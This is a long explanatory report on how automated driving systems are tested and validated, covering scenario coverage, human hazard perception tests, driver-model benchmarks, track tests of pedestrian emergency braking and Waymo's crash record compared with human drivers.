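The 14 scenarios in Mcity's licensing test represent 63.3 per cent of crashes in one Michigan county, by the researchers' revised count. If an ADS never crashed in those types of situation and matched human drivers in all others, its crash rate would be 37 per cent of the human rate. If it were instead 2.7 times as likely as people to crash in the other situations, its overall crash rate would be about the same as the human rate. The 63.3 per cent figure is also based on human drivers' crashes, and an ADS may crash in places where people almost never do, such as beside a wall with a photograph of a street on it.

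Coverage can instead refer to combinations of conditions. Ten factors, such as weather, lighting and traffic density, with four possible values each, have more than a million complete combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) looks for the smallest set of tests that covers all pairs or triples of the factors that matter, then adds cases in high-risk regions until the estimated success rate is precise enough.

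A set like this can still miss a fault that appears only when four conditions occur together. Koopman, Kane and Black describe an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the carriageway. If each factor had four possible values, 30 random tests would have about an 11 per cent chance of including that exact combination. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still treats defining meaningful coverage as an open challenge.

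Scenario results can support a claim about risk per mile if testers also know how often each scenario occurs. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reviews methods of this kind. In outline, the tester multiplies the frequency $\lambda_i$ of each scenario by the probability $p_i$ that the vehicle crashes in it, then adds the results:

$$\text{crash rate} = \sum_i \lambda_i\,p_i$$

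300,000 simulated cut-ins without a crash show with 95 per cent confidence that the vehicle crashes in fewer than one in 100,000 cut-ins. If cut-ins occur every 50 miles, a fleet would have to drive about 15 million miles to meet that many. Simulation can replace that driving if the simulator is accurate and the simulated cut-ins are representative.

The sum is only as complete as its list of scenarios. The figures here are invented.

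| Scenario | How often it occurs | Crashes per occurrence | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in | Every 50 miles | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 |
| Unprotected left turn | Every 5 miles | 1 in 2 million | 0.1 |
| Police officer overrides a traffic light | Every 5,000 miles | 1 in 100 | 2.0 |

If the testers leave out the police officer, they get 0.3 crashes per million miles, a tenth of the Michigan rate, instead of the true total of 2.3. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation* reports that an earlier study of this approach ended by calling for more research into which categories a complete assessment would need.

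### The "unknown unsafe" category

The international standard ISO 21448 addresses this gap. It covers "safety of the intended functionality", which the trade publication EVMagz says concerns hazards that can emerge even when every component works as designed. For example, a camera in perfect condition may still fail to detect a pedestrian in light haze.

Engineers who follow the standard divide scenarios by whether anyone knows about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely. They aim to reduce the number of unsafe scenarios, both known and unknown. Known ones require a repair or a restriction on where the vehicle drives. Unknown ones are harder because somebody has to discover them first. Autoware's freeze at the small roundabout was an unknown unsafe scenario until Liu and colleagues found it in their simulated laps, after which the developers could fix it.

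Automated search can reduce the number of simulations needed to find failures. Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, tested planning software in simulation on a straight two-lane motorway. After a few initial runs, a statistical model predicted how dangerous the untested speeds and positions would be. The researchers used these predictions to choose the next run, then updated the model with the result. They found the same groups of failures as a full grid of tests, with 10 to 100 times fewer simulations.

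The search covered only the quantities the researchers chose to vary, so it could find an unexpected speed at which the planner left the road but not an unexpected kind of obstacle. A search like this also does not estimate how often the failures would occur in real driving. To estimate that, the tester has to know how common each case is, as in the importance sampling behind Mcity's crash estimate.

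Kodiak, which develops self-driving lorries, says it uses a probabilistic risk assessment to estimate collision rates at different levels of severity, drawing on road tests and simulation rather than fleet miles alone. According to EVMagz, the company treats areas with little evidence as uncertainties instead of making assumptions about them. This avoids counting a poorly tested scenario as safe, but the company still cannot assign a risk to a scenario nobody there has thought of.

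### Whether surprises have something in common

The main reply to the heavy-tail argument is that a vehicle does not need to have encountered a surprise before to handle it. A mattress, a fallen tree and a lost ladder all require the car to notice that something blocks its path and to stop or go round it safely. Suppose the 1,000 kinds of surprise make only 20 different demands on the vehicle, each equally often. Each demand then arises every 200,000 miles, so after 10 million miles the fleet has encountered each one about 50 times. If the vehicle learns to meet these demands whatever the object, very few surprises will require something new of it.

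In *How do we prepare for rare and odd situations on the road?* (2015), Waymo accepted that more than a million miles of driving would not cover every situation. It had set up a team to invent rare situations and stage them on a test track. Koopman wrote in 2018 that generalising from recorded driving to whole classes of unusual situation would help, but he did not think it would be enough.

Some of the rarest behaviour on the road seems to follow a simple pattern. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* that a curve with only one or two parameters describes the variability of both human and automated driving, including its extremes. If so, testers can use common behaviour to estimate how often extreme versions of it occur. A power law also has a heavy tail. For example, if the chance of exceeding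 a given deviation falls with the cube of its size, a deviation ten times as large is 1,000 times rarer, whereas under a bell curve it would practically never happen. The finding therefore supports both Koopman's concern about rare events and the hope of predicting them. However, it covers only how vehicles move, so it doesn't help predict hazards such as a mattress in the road.

The Fail2Drive results suggest that current research models learn some demands shared across situations, such as slowing for something in the road, much better than others. RoG-DAgger learned to stop at blocked roads without training on any, so this kind of generalisation is possible.

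Koopman's stop-sign example is harder to answer in this way. Its two scenes look almost the same but require different actions, so a system that relies on resemblance would get one of them wrong. Koopman also asks what a car would do about a student with a large stop sign printed on a T-shirt. How well the reply works depends on how many surprises are like the mattress, where similar scenes call for similar actions, and how many are like the hand-held sign, but nobody has a reliable count of either.

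### Crashes in ordinary conditions

Liu and colleagues cite a finding from crash records that more than 90 per cent of automated-vehicle crashes happened in ordinary conditions. They say this contradicts the common belief that testing should focus mainly on rare cases.

Rare conditions can be more dangerous per mile even when most crashes happen in ordinary ones. If 99 per cent of miles were driven in ordinary conditions and 90 per cent of crashes happened there, the remaining 1 per cent of miles would have 10 per cent of the crashes, a crash rate 11 times as high. A simple count of crashes also gives a scraped bumper the same weight as a death.

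A situation that looks ordinary to a person may be unusual for the software. Koopman defines an edge case as anything missing or under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. A crash on a clear day beside a person in a yellow raincoat could therefore be ordinary in the crash records but an edge case for the developer. But he also says that any mistake without an equipment fault involves an edge case by definition. No crash record could then be evidence that edge cases matter less than people think, so his version of the claim is hard to test.

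Unusual conditions should also account for a larger share of crashes as a system improves, because developers find frequent faults first. Suppose a fleet has 90 crashes in ordinary conditions and 10 in unusual ones. If engineers eliminate 95 per cent of the ordinary crashes and none of the others, 4.5 ordinary crashes remain for every 10 unusual ones. Unusual conditions then account for 69 per cent of crashes, up from 10 per cent, although they are no more dangerous than before.

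## Whether judgement can be tested at all

Even with enough test cases, a tester has to decide what to score in each one. Licensing authorities have faced this problem with human drivers for decades, and some now give a separate test for the part of driving closest to road judgement.

### The road test and the film test

In a practical road test, the candidate drives in ordinary traffic while an examiner notes mistakes. In Britain, a candidate fails for one serious or dangerous fault, or for more than 15 minor ones. The examiner can mark only what happens during the drive, so a candidate who would brake too late for a child running into the road loses no marks if no child runs out.

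A hazard perception test ensures that candidates see hazards by showing them film shot from the driver's seat. They respond when a hazard starts to develop. The British version gives up to five points per hazard, with more for an earlier click. Candidates who click in a regular pattern during a clip get no points for it. *The effects of orally ingested Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol on drivers' hazard perception*, a study of medicinal cannabis users, describes a research version in which people click on the road user who is about to cause a conflict. Their score is their average response time over 30 clips. The study also reports that scores on an earlier form of this test predicted how often people braked heavily in everyday driving.

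The film test measures more than eyesight. *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response* cites studies in which young novices spotted hazards about as soon as experienced drivers did, but then took longer to respond. The novices apparently needed more time to recognise the danger.

Wu, Sun and Gu (2021), in *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers*, warn that reaction time may not separate novices from experienced drivers in developing countries, where everyone meets hazards often. They instead used a "What happens next?" test, in which the film cuts to black and the candidate answers questions about what was developing.

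### Links between test results and crashes

In the largest study covered here, *Attempts at the practical on road driving test*, Boufous, Ivers and colleagues (2011) linked the test attempts of 20,822 New South Wales drivers aged 17 to 24 to police crash reports. They controlled for social background, behaviour and how the drivers had learned. People who had failed the hazard perception test at least twice had 1.83 times the crash risk of those who passed first time (95 per cent confidence interval 1.27 to 2.63). In rural and remote areas the ratio was 5.53, but the interval ran from 1.63 to 18.71, so the size of that effect is very uncertain.

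The road test also had some predictive value. Drivers who had failed it at least four times crashed more than those who passed on the first attempt, with a ratio of 2.10 among women. But candidates who fail four times are unusual, so we can infer little from them about the difference between passing on the first attempt and passing on the second.

*Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?* (Horswill, Hill and Wetton, 2015) found that Queensland drivers who failed the test were 25 per cent more likely to crash during normal driving, as opposed to parking or reversing, in the following year (confidence interval 6 to 48 per cent), after controlling for age, sex and how much they drove. The researchers derived the pass mark from a statistical curve that shows how well each possible cut-off separates two groups. If they chose it using the same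 drivers' crashes, the 25 per cent is probably a little too high. However, the Dutch road-safety institute's *How useful is hazard perception as part of driver training* points out that drivers who failed spent an extra year barred from driving in the dark or with friends in the car, which should have reduced their crashes.

A 25 per cent difference in crash rates can matter across a whole state but is of little use for predicting whether one driver will crash. Suppose 20 per cent of candidates fail the test, and 6 per cent of those who pass crash within a year. Then 7.5 per cent of those who fail will crash, so more than nine in ten of them won't. About 76 per cent of the drivers who crash will have passed the test.

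Estimates for Britain, which introduced its film test in 2002, are less settled. A case study for the REF, in which British universities document the effects of their research, associates the test with an 11 per cent reduction in certain types of crash, but the university had an interest in a large figure. Compono's *We've tested whether new drivers can see danger for 20 years*, a company blog post, puts the benefit in a large British study at about 3 per cent, though this may be for a different comparison. *Hazard perception testing* describes an earlier British trial that found a link with crashes, but the link was not statistically significant after allowing for age, mileage and experience.

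If crashes fall after a country introduces a test, the cause may be the training learners do for it rather than the test's ability to identify dangerous drivers. The British transport research body TRL recommended the test partly because it would be the most effective way to get learners to train in spotting hazards. If that training prevents crashes, the test could be worth having even if its scores ranked individuals poorly. Preparation was part of this test's purpose, although it weakens a test as evidence about a machine.

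Neither test measures what a driver wants to do. West and Hall (1998), in *Accident liability of novice drivers*, followed 809 learners for a year after the test. Instructors' ratings of skill and hours of practice predicted who would pass, while learners' attitudes to breaking rules were among the factors that appeared to predict crashes. The report on the same research concluded that some candidates may have adequate skill but be at high risk because of their motivation. An automated vehicle has no human motives, but its developer decides how it weighs progress against caution. A car that can recognise a dangerous gap between parked vans may still drive past too fast because of that setting.

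### Why a pass is only one stage

Many authorities respond to these limits with graduated licensing, which gives new drivers freedoms in steps. In 2008 Queensland introduced its film test for provisional licence holders who had already been driving alone. They had to pass it to leave the first provisional stage (University of Queensland, 2008). Britain does not ban new drivers from driving at night or carrying young passengers, but a new driver who collects six penalty points within two years loses the licence and has to start again as a learner.

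*A review of CAV safety benchmarking* (Reed, Balcombe and colleagues, 2021) cites research suggesting that a driver's collision risk is likely to be higher in the first 1,000 miles after getting a licence than at any later time. New drivers have passed every test but still have much to learn, so the licence evidently certifies that they are ready to learn alone.

An ADS does not learn on its own in this way. If its software is unchanged, it drives no better after a month on the road, although its developer may have learned what to fix.

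An ADS could not take the film test unchanged either. Software that flagged every pedestrian on sight would react faster than most people, so the examiner would have to count false alarms too. The ADS also would not control the filmed car, so the test could not show how the candidate would respond to a hazard. Peña-Suárez, Eisman and colleagues raised the same problem about people when they asked whether predicting a hazard correctly leads to the right response. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to test judgement in machines.

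### Comparison with a model driver

One approach is to run the ADS and a mathematical model of a good driver through the same situation. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, includes two such models. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the models separate crashes the ADS has to prevent from crashes nobody could reasonably prevent.

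In the first model, the driver notices a cut-in when the other car strays more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds. The second model slows gently for a developing risk, at up to 4 m/s², and brakes at up to 6 m/s² when a collision is imminent.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from SHRP2, the American study of everyday driving. In each case, they replaced the human driver's braking with a model's. The first model generally braked later than the human had and crashed in three cases. The second generally braked much earlier, possibly because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements.

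The comparison favoured the humans. All 38 had avoided a crash, and the selection left out drivers who were distracted or who had swerved instead of braking. A model of an average driver would probably do worse than a group chosen partly for its success. Still, a model that crashes where real people did not is a poor standard of competence, and Olleja and colleagues concluded that the models need substantial improvement before regulators rely on them. Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026) reports that a European project called BERTHA has since developed models that represent a wider variety of human driving.

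Waymo uses a stricter model in city traffic. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, compare the company's software with an imaginary driver who is sober and always has their eyes on the conflict, whereas every real driver looks away sometimes. The model's response time comes from data on attentive humans, and it is shorter when a danger emerges suddenly than when it builds up slowly. The simulation tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, then counts the best result as the model's.

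Waymo groups the scenarios by type of conflict. To pass, the ADS must do at least as well as the model in every group, though not in every scenario, at avoiding both collisions overall and collisions likely to cause serious injury. Waymo also repeats about 70 scenarios on a track to check that the simulator does not understate the number of collisions.

The tests include some difficult cases, such as a pedestrian jumping from the back of a double-parked lorry, but they cover only urgent responses to somebody else's surprising action. Slowing for the lorry beforehand would probably make the emergency easier to handle, but a car would get no separate credit for it. A system with very fast reactions could match the model without anticipating anything. Waymo presents the method as one of several it uses before a launch, so this limits what the result can show about judgement but is not a fault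 in the company's wider process.

### The pedestrian who does not appear

Reddy, Nassif and colleagues argue in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024) that simulated scenario tests focus too heavily on avoiding collisions.

Suppose the van hides part of the pavement, and anyone stepping out from behind it would come into view 20 m ahead of the car. Take the first UN model as the driver, with 1.15 seconds before braking starts and 0.6 seconds for the brakes to reach their full 7.6 m/s². Multiplying the earlier formula for cut-ins by the car's speed $v$, in metres per second, gives the stopping distance in metres:

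$$d = v\left(1.15 + \frac{0.6}{2}\right) + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 7.6}$$

The distances are longer than in the earlier examples, which assumed a machine that starts to brake after 0.1 seconds.

| Speed past the van | Stopping distance | Margin within 20 m | If nobody steps out | If somebody steps out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 33 m | −13 m | No collision | Hits the pedestrian at about 48 km/h |
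| 30 km/h | 17 m | +3 m | No collision | Stops about 3 m short |

At 50 km/h the driver has barely begun to brake when the car reaches the pedestrian. But if nobody steps out, both cars get a perfect score on a test that counts collisions. If somebody steps out once in 10,000 passes, the faster car has a 90 per cent chance of completing 1,000 passes without a collision. It would even score higher on progress, since it covers 40 m about two seconds sooner than a car travelling at 30 km/h.

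In *Why fewer crashes doesn't always mean better safety*, Reed compares this way of counting to the pilots' saying that any landing you can walk away from is a good one.

The margin in the third column is a better measure, because a tester can calculate it on every pass, even when no one appears. This is easy in simulation, where the tester knows exactly what the van hides. On the road, the tester would have to reconstruct what the car could see from its sensor recordings, which is harder but possible.

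A developer could still satisfy this measure with a simple rule, such as never passing a parked van at more than 30 km/h. That limit would sometimes be too low and sometimes too high. If a child could appear only 5 m ahead, the same driver would have to pass at about 11 km/h to be sure of stopping. People don't pass every parked vehicle that slowly, and city traffic would be very slow if they did. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) interprets "careful" as being aware of risk in time, but warns that an overcautious model makes a vehicle less useful.

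A test of judgement therefore has to measure how caution changes with the scene. One van might be parked outside a school with its side door open, and an identical van beside a high fence with no pavement. A careful driver would slow much more for the first. If the car passes both at the same speed, it has either failed to slow enough for the school or slowed needlessly beside the fence. The tester can then change details that should not matter, such as the van's colour, to check that the car's speed doesn't depend on them.

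Formulas for safe distances can miss some of the caution a good driver shows. Reed and colleagues reviewed two of them, Mobileye's "responsibility-sensitive safety" and Nvidia's "safety force field". They observed that a good driver may slow down for a nearby pedestrian even when that person could not reach the car's path. A calculation based only on possible collisions would give no reason to slow down.

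### Digital commentary driving

British police drivers train by saying aloud, as they drive, what they see, what they expect to happen and what they plan to do about it. An instructor can then tell whether a driver slowed down because of a van or just happened to be driving slowly. Reed and colleagues proposed an equivalent for automated vehicles, which they call digital commentary driving.

The vehicle would keep a standard record of the objects it had detected, how it predicted they would move, which it treated as the greatest hazards, and the path and speed it planned. Each estimate would include a confidence level. If the vehicle broke a traffic rule, it would also record why, which could help an examiner distinguish a sensible detour round a fallen tree from a mistake. Only the regulator would see the record, and the developer could keep the underlying software secret.

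This proposal drew on a literature review and interviews with six people, and it did not include a trial. Reed and colleagues recommended next steps, including comparing the records of automated vehicles with those of expert human drivers.

Human commentary is informative partly because speech is slow. Reed and colleagues cite an estimate that speech conveys about 39 bits of information per second. A driver on a busy street has to choose what to mention, and the choice reveals their priorities. Reed and colleagues expect a digital record to take up about a megabyte per hour, nearly 60 times as much, so a machine can list every parked car and lamp post without having to choose. The ranking of hazards is therefore the most useful part of the record for testing judgement, but an end-to-end network might not produce one. A developer could add software that generates a plausible ranking afterwards,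 but that ranking might have little to do with why the car braked.

The hidden pedestrian is a problem for this method too, because the proposed record lists objects the vehicle has detected, and the software has not detected anyone behind the van. The software would need to record the van, or the space behind it, as a hazard. Even then, a car could log the van as the top hazard and still drive past at 50 km/h. An examiner should compare the record with the car's speed, then remove the van from a simulated copy of the scene to see whether both change.

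In MotorPro's *How do we keep AVs safe on the road*, Reed accepted that such data would not itself define careful and competent driving, the standard in British law. It would give regulators consistent records for working out benchmarks.

### Knowledge exams for language models

Driving-knowledge exams are much easier to run. For *DriveQA*, Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar (2025) collected official driver's handbooks from all 50 US states and Washington, DC, and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write multiple-choice questions from them. People checked the results. The exam has 26,000 text questions and 448,000 image questions, most of them made in the CARLA simulator. The image questions cover right of way at junctions and 220 types of road sign.

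GPT-4o answered 92 per cent of the text questions correctly when it could consult passages from the handbooks and reason step by step. On a harder set, its score fell to 79 per cent. It recognised about 94 per cent of signs, but answered only 51 to 60 per cent of the right-of-way questions correctly, depending on the junction and the camera angle. Guessing would give 25 per cent. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

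The effect of training a model on the exam is more lasting evidence. Mini-InternVL, a small model, initially did no better than guessing on the junction questions. After training on DriveQA, it scored 74 to 87 per cent on them, well above GPT-4o, and 91 to 97 per cent on simulated signs, roughly the same as GPT-4o. On 1,303 photographs of real streets, the training raised its score from 57 to 69 per cent, so it had learned something general, but GPT-4o scored 85 per cent without the extra training. The two models had looked equally good at reading signs in the exam, though GPT-4o was clearly better at reading real ones.

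Wei and colleagues also found that training on the exam slightly improved two models' planned paths on real recordings. The average path error fell from 3.06 to 2.71 m for one and from 2.98 to 2.91 m for the other. Path error poorly predicts how well a model drives in closed loop, so this is weak evidence of better driving.

A model could answer every question in Wei and colleagues' exam correctly and still have no road judgement. The answer to a right-of-way question depends on the rule, and a still picture cannot show that the other driver is approaching too fast to stop. Autoware had the right of way in its roundabout crashes at Mcity, but it should have given way. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their exam mainly covers "static, structured knowledge" and does little to test whether a model recognises a pedestrian's intentions. Failing the exam would still be informative, because a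 model can hardly judge when to make an exception if it can't work out who should go first.

### Whether judgement can be reduced to test cases

Some people would object that none of these methods can test judgement, because judgement is not a list of correct responses and so can't be tested with a list of cases. Kant gave a general form of the argument in the *Critique of Pure Reason*. If applying a rule well required a further rule, applying that one would require another, so at some point a person has to see that a case falls under a rule without using another rule to decide. For example, a driver told to slow for hazards still has to recognise that a particular van on a particular street is a hazard.

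Driving manuals depend on drivers' judgement. Reed and colleagues note that Britain's Highway Code leaves much open to interpretation, so people rely on their instincts for safety and cooperation. They regard driving as infinitely variable even within a narrow operational design domain, and found no specific, quantitative guidance for assessing automated vehicles in such a domain.

Judgement may still show in behaviour, and so be testable, even though the objection is right that no list can define it. Medical examiners cannot list every patient a doctor will meet, but they can present unfamiliar cases and see whether the candidate notices what matters. The hazard perception studies give some support for this in driving. A few dozen film clips show almost none of the streets a new driver will use, but the results still had some relation to crashes there.

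For machines, the cases need to vary so that no single cue or fixed habit gives the right answer every time. Pairs such as the two vans help, because a car that always slows or never slows gets one of the two wrong. A car that guessed independently each time would get both right in a quarter of pairs, and would have about a one in a million chance of getting ten pairs right in a row. A learned shortcut is a more serious worry than guessing, since it might work for all ten. The tester has to keep inventing pairs on which likely shortcuts would fail, and can never prove that no shortcut remains.

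Examiners also need to know what the right response is, and careful drivers differ on this. One way to find out is to give experienced drivers the same test cases. If 20 of them passed the van outside the school at speeds from 20 to 35 km/h, an automated car doing 28 km/h would be within the range of good judgement, and one doing 50 would not. At 38 km/h, the examiners would have to decide for themselves.

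## Whether test scores have predicted crashes

For human drivers, researchers can compare test results with later crash records. Few automated systems have both. The two best examples are pedestrian automatic emergency braking, which testers have rated on tracks for years, and Waymo's robotaxis.

### Braking for pedestrians by day and by night

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking warns the driver and brakes when the car is about to hit a pedestrian. It is a driver assistance function, so a human does the rest of the driving. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, tests it on a track with dummies and rates it basic, advanced or superior. In 2019 IIHS began requiring one of the top two ratings for its safety awards. At the time, one in five vehicles it tested earned the top rating, and two years later nearly half of the systems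 did.

IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports a study of nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes by Jessica Cicchino, the institute's vice president of research. She compared cars of the same model with and without automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. Cars with the system hit pedestrians 27 per cent less often, and their rate of pedestrian crashes with injuries was 30 per cent lower. She adjusted for drivers' age and sex and for headlight quality. As a second check, described in *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*, she compared pedestrian crashes with a type of crash that the system could not affect, which helps to correct for owners who drive more.

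For about 650 of the crashes, she also knew the lighting, the speed limit and whether the car was turning.

| Condition | Change in the odds of a pedestrian crash |
|---|---|
| Daylight | −32% |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial lighting | −33% |
| Night, without street lighting | No difference |
| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | −32% |
| Speed limit of 30 to 35 mph | −34% |
| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | No reduction |
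| Car turning | No reduction |

The study had so few crashes in each group that it could have missed a small benefit in the dark. But the gap matters, because more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads, according to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022). A system that prevented none of those deaths and a third of all other pedestrian deaths would prevent only about a fifth overall.

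The track rating had not revealed this weakness because IIHS ran the test in daylight. When its engineers repeated the test in full darkness with eight small SUVs, most did worse. Apart from the Volkswagen Taos, which used only radar, the SUVs typically fell from superior to advanced with high beams and to basic with low beams. The Taos did about as well in the dark as in daylight, but it had been the worst of the eight in daylight. The Honda CR-V and Volvo XC40 had the top headlight rating but came last with low beams. IIHS then added a night rating.

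### Reflective clothing

The dummies in the standard night test wear black shirts and blue trousers, so the rating does not cover other clothing. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 models towards an adult dummy at 25 mph (40 km/h), varying its clothing and the lighting at the crossing. The Subaru Forester had the top night rating and the Honda CR-V had the second-highest. IIHS had not rated the Mazda CX-5 at night.

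IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average speed reduction with low beams for the two cars that performed poorly. The US government recommends 20 lux of light at a crossing.

| Car | Light at the crossing | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
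| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The Honda hit the dummy in 84 per cent of its runs and the Mazda in 88 per cent. Neither slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, a pattern similar to the one on road workers' clothing. Human drivers quickly recognise a person from the way these strips move. The Forester stopped in time in every run but one, in which it lost more than 80 per cent of its speed.

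Results in one condition were a poor guide to results in similar ones. The Honda almost stopped for white clothing at 10 lux but slowed much less at 20 lux, although the extra light should have helped. This is a problem for any test that treats a pass in one case as evidence about similar cases, as Mcity's licensing test does.

### What the braking results say about track tests

The evidence for track tests is that braking systems which stop cars for dummies also prevent real crashes. The tests in darkness also matched the crash records, since the systems braked poorly on the track and had no measurable benefit on unlit roads. After IIHS began rating the systems, manufacturers fitted them to more cars and their scores improved.

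But the order of events is evidence against using the tests as a forecast, because crash records revealed the weakness in the dark first, after people had bought the cars. A track test could have found it earlier if IIHS had run the test in the dark. Similarly, the night rating could have caught the problem with reflective strips if a dummy had worn them.

Cicchino also compared cars with and without the system, rather than cars with high and low ratings. Her study therefore shows that the function works, but not that a system rated superior prevents more crashes than one rated basic. Showing that would require crash rates for each rating, with similar cars and drivers in each group.

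Even if the ratings predicted crashes very well, they would still be evidence about mechanical skill, because the dummy is already crossing when the car has to respond.

### Waymo's tests before launch

Waymo's collision-avoidance tests evaluate a whole automated driving system by comparing it with a model of an attentive driver. Kusano and colleagues explain that the model responds faster in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than in those with vehicles, which makes the standard stricter where people are most exposed. A simulated crash with a pedestrian counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated risk of serious injury is at least 1.5 per cent for a child or 10 per cent for an adult.

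Before its cars went driverless in San Francisco, Waymo adapted tests from Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. It found that places with more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in Chandler, so engineers added scenarios in which someone suddenly steps out of a crowd into the road or a scooter rider swerves out of a crossing. The tests run in simulation, mostly on sensor data recorded on a track. Bocchino and colleagues say Waymo had staged more than 40,000 different scenarios on the track by 2022.

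A pass on these tests predicts only that the vehicle should cope with sudden conflicts about as well as an attentive person would. It does not predict a crash rate, because Kusano and colleagues did not weight the scenarios by how often they occur. Their aim was to check that the software could respond to each kind of conflict.

Waymo has also tested its software in simulations of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver whose action started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Kusano and colleagues report that the attentive-driver model, in the responding role, reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent. The 82 and 84 per cent figures are not directly comparable, because the first is the share of crashes avoided and the second is a reduction in injury risk.

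The reconstructions show that Waymo's software can avoid many crashes that killed people. Because every case was based on a crash involving human drivers, the reconstructions cannot measure how often the software would cause crashes that a human driver would not.

### Waymo's record on the road

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS preprint, is the newest independent comparison. It covers about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, excluding motorways. Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026 and include Atlanta.

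| Analysis | Outcome | Waymo crashes | Difference from human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | Crashes a person would report to police | 64 | −68% | −60% to −75% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Crashes with injuries | 14 | −81% | −68% to −89% |
| Waymo | Crashes with any reported injury | about 182 | −82% | −79% to −85% |
| Waymo | An airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | −82% | −77% to −85% |
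| Waymo | Serious injury or death | about 3 | −95% | −85% to −99% |

Waymo publishes its intervals as bars on a chart. The counts and intervals given here for its analysis are approximations calculated from its published rates and mileage. These calculated intervals leave out uncertainty about the human rate.

The independent analysis still relied on Waymo's mileage data and the crash reports Waymo had filed with the government. Two of the three IIHS researchers had also worked with Waymo staff on a checklist for this kind of study. But the researchers used a different method from Waymo's and reached a similar figure for injuries, which makes it less likely that either result comes from Waymo's choices.

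Estimates of the human crash rate can vary widely depending on how they are calculated. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS used 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most and adjusts for unreported injury crashes. The IIHS figure covers a much larger urban area, including Oakland, and isn't adjusted for unreported crashes.

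Teoh and colleagues also had to decide which of Waymo's incidents a person would have reported to the police. From descriptions of 372 driverless incidents, they judged that 25 clearly would have been reported and 39 might have been. Their 68 per cent reduction includes both groups. With only the 25 clear cases, it would have been about 88 per cent. If they had counted all 372, Waymo's rate would have been 83 per cent higher than the human one, but that would have compared all of Waymo's incidents, however minor, with only the human crashes reported to the police.

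The results for particular kinds of crash are less certain. Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, based on two crashes. Other vehicles hit them from behind 40 per cent less often, but the uncertainty interval runs from 65 per cent less to 3 per cent more. The IIHS data contained only three police-reportable crashes with cyclists, too few to show whether Waymo did better or worse than people. Waymo's longer record includes nine cyclist crashes with injuries, compared with the 65 Waymo would expect from human drivers.

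About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people were at risk of injury. This probably explains part of the difference in injury crashes. It does not explain Waymo's similar result for airbags, which deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

### Why the agreement does not prove prediction

Waymo passed its own tests and then had far fewer crashes than human drivers. This is what we would expect if the tests were useful, and a poor crash record would have been strong evidence against them. But we can't tell from one developer whether higher scores go with lower crash rates.

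A developer whose system fails such tests should not put it on the road without a driver, so there is no crash record for a failed system. Cruise might have provided a useful comparison. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes in its driverless service before it stopped in October 2023, but they lacked the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

Waymo's software has also changed since Kusano and colleagues described the tests in 2022. In the IIHS data, Waymo drove about half a million driverless miles that year and 40 million in 2024, so later versions drove nearly all of the recorded miles. Waymo says it evaluates every new release, but its crash figures combine releases, so nobody can match a release's test score with its crashes.

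The crash record also depends on where the cars drive. Both analyses leave out motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have pointed out that the cars use only urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Waymo chose those areas and expanded as its confidence grew, so its choice of areas could have kept crashes low even if the test scores predicted little.

On the road, the software can also get advice from remote staff about confusing or uncommon scenes, which it cannot do in the simulated tests. Waymo says this advice is part of why it has been able to expand safely. The crash record therefore reflects how well both the software and the staff perform, especially in scenes that call for judgement.

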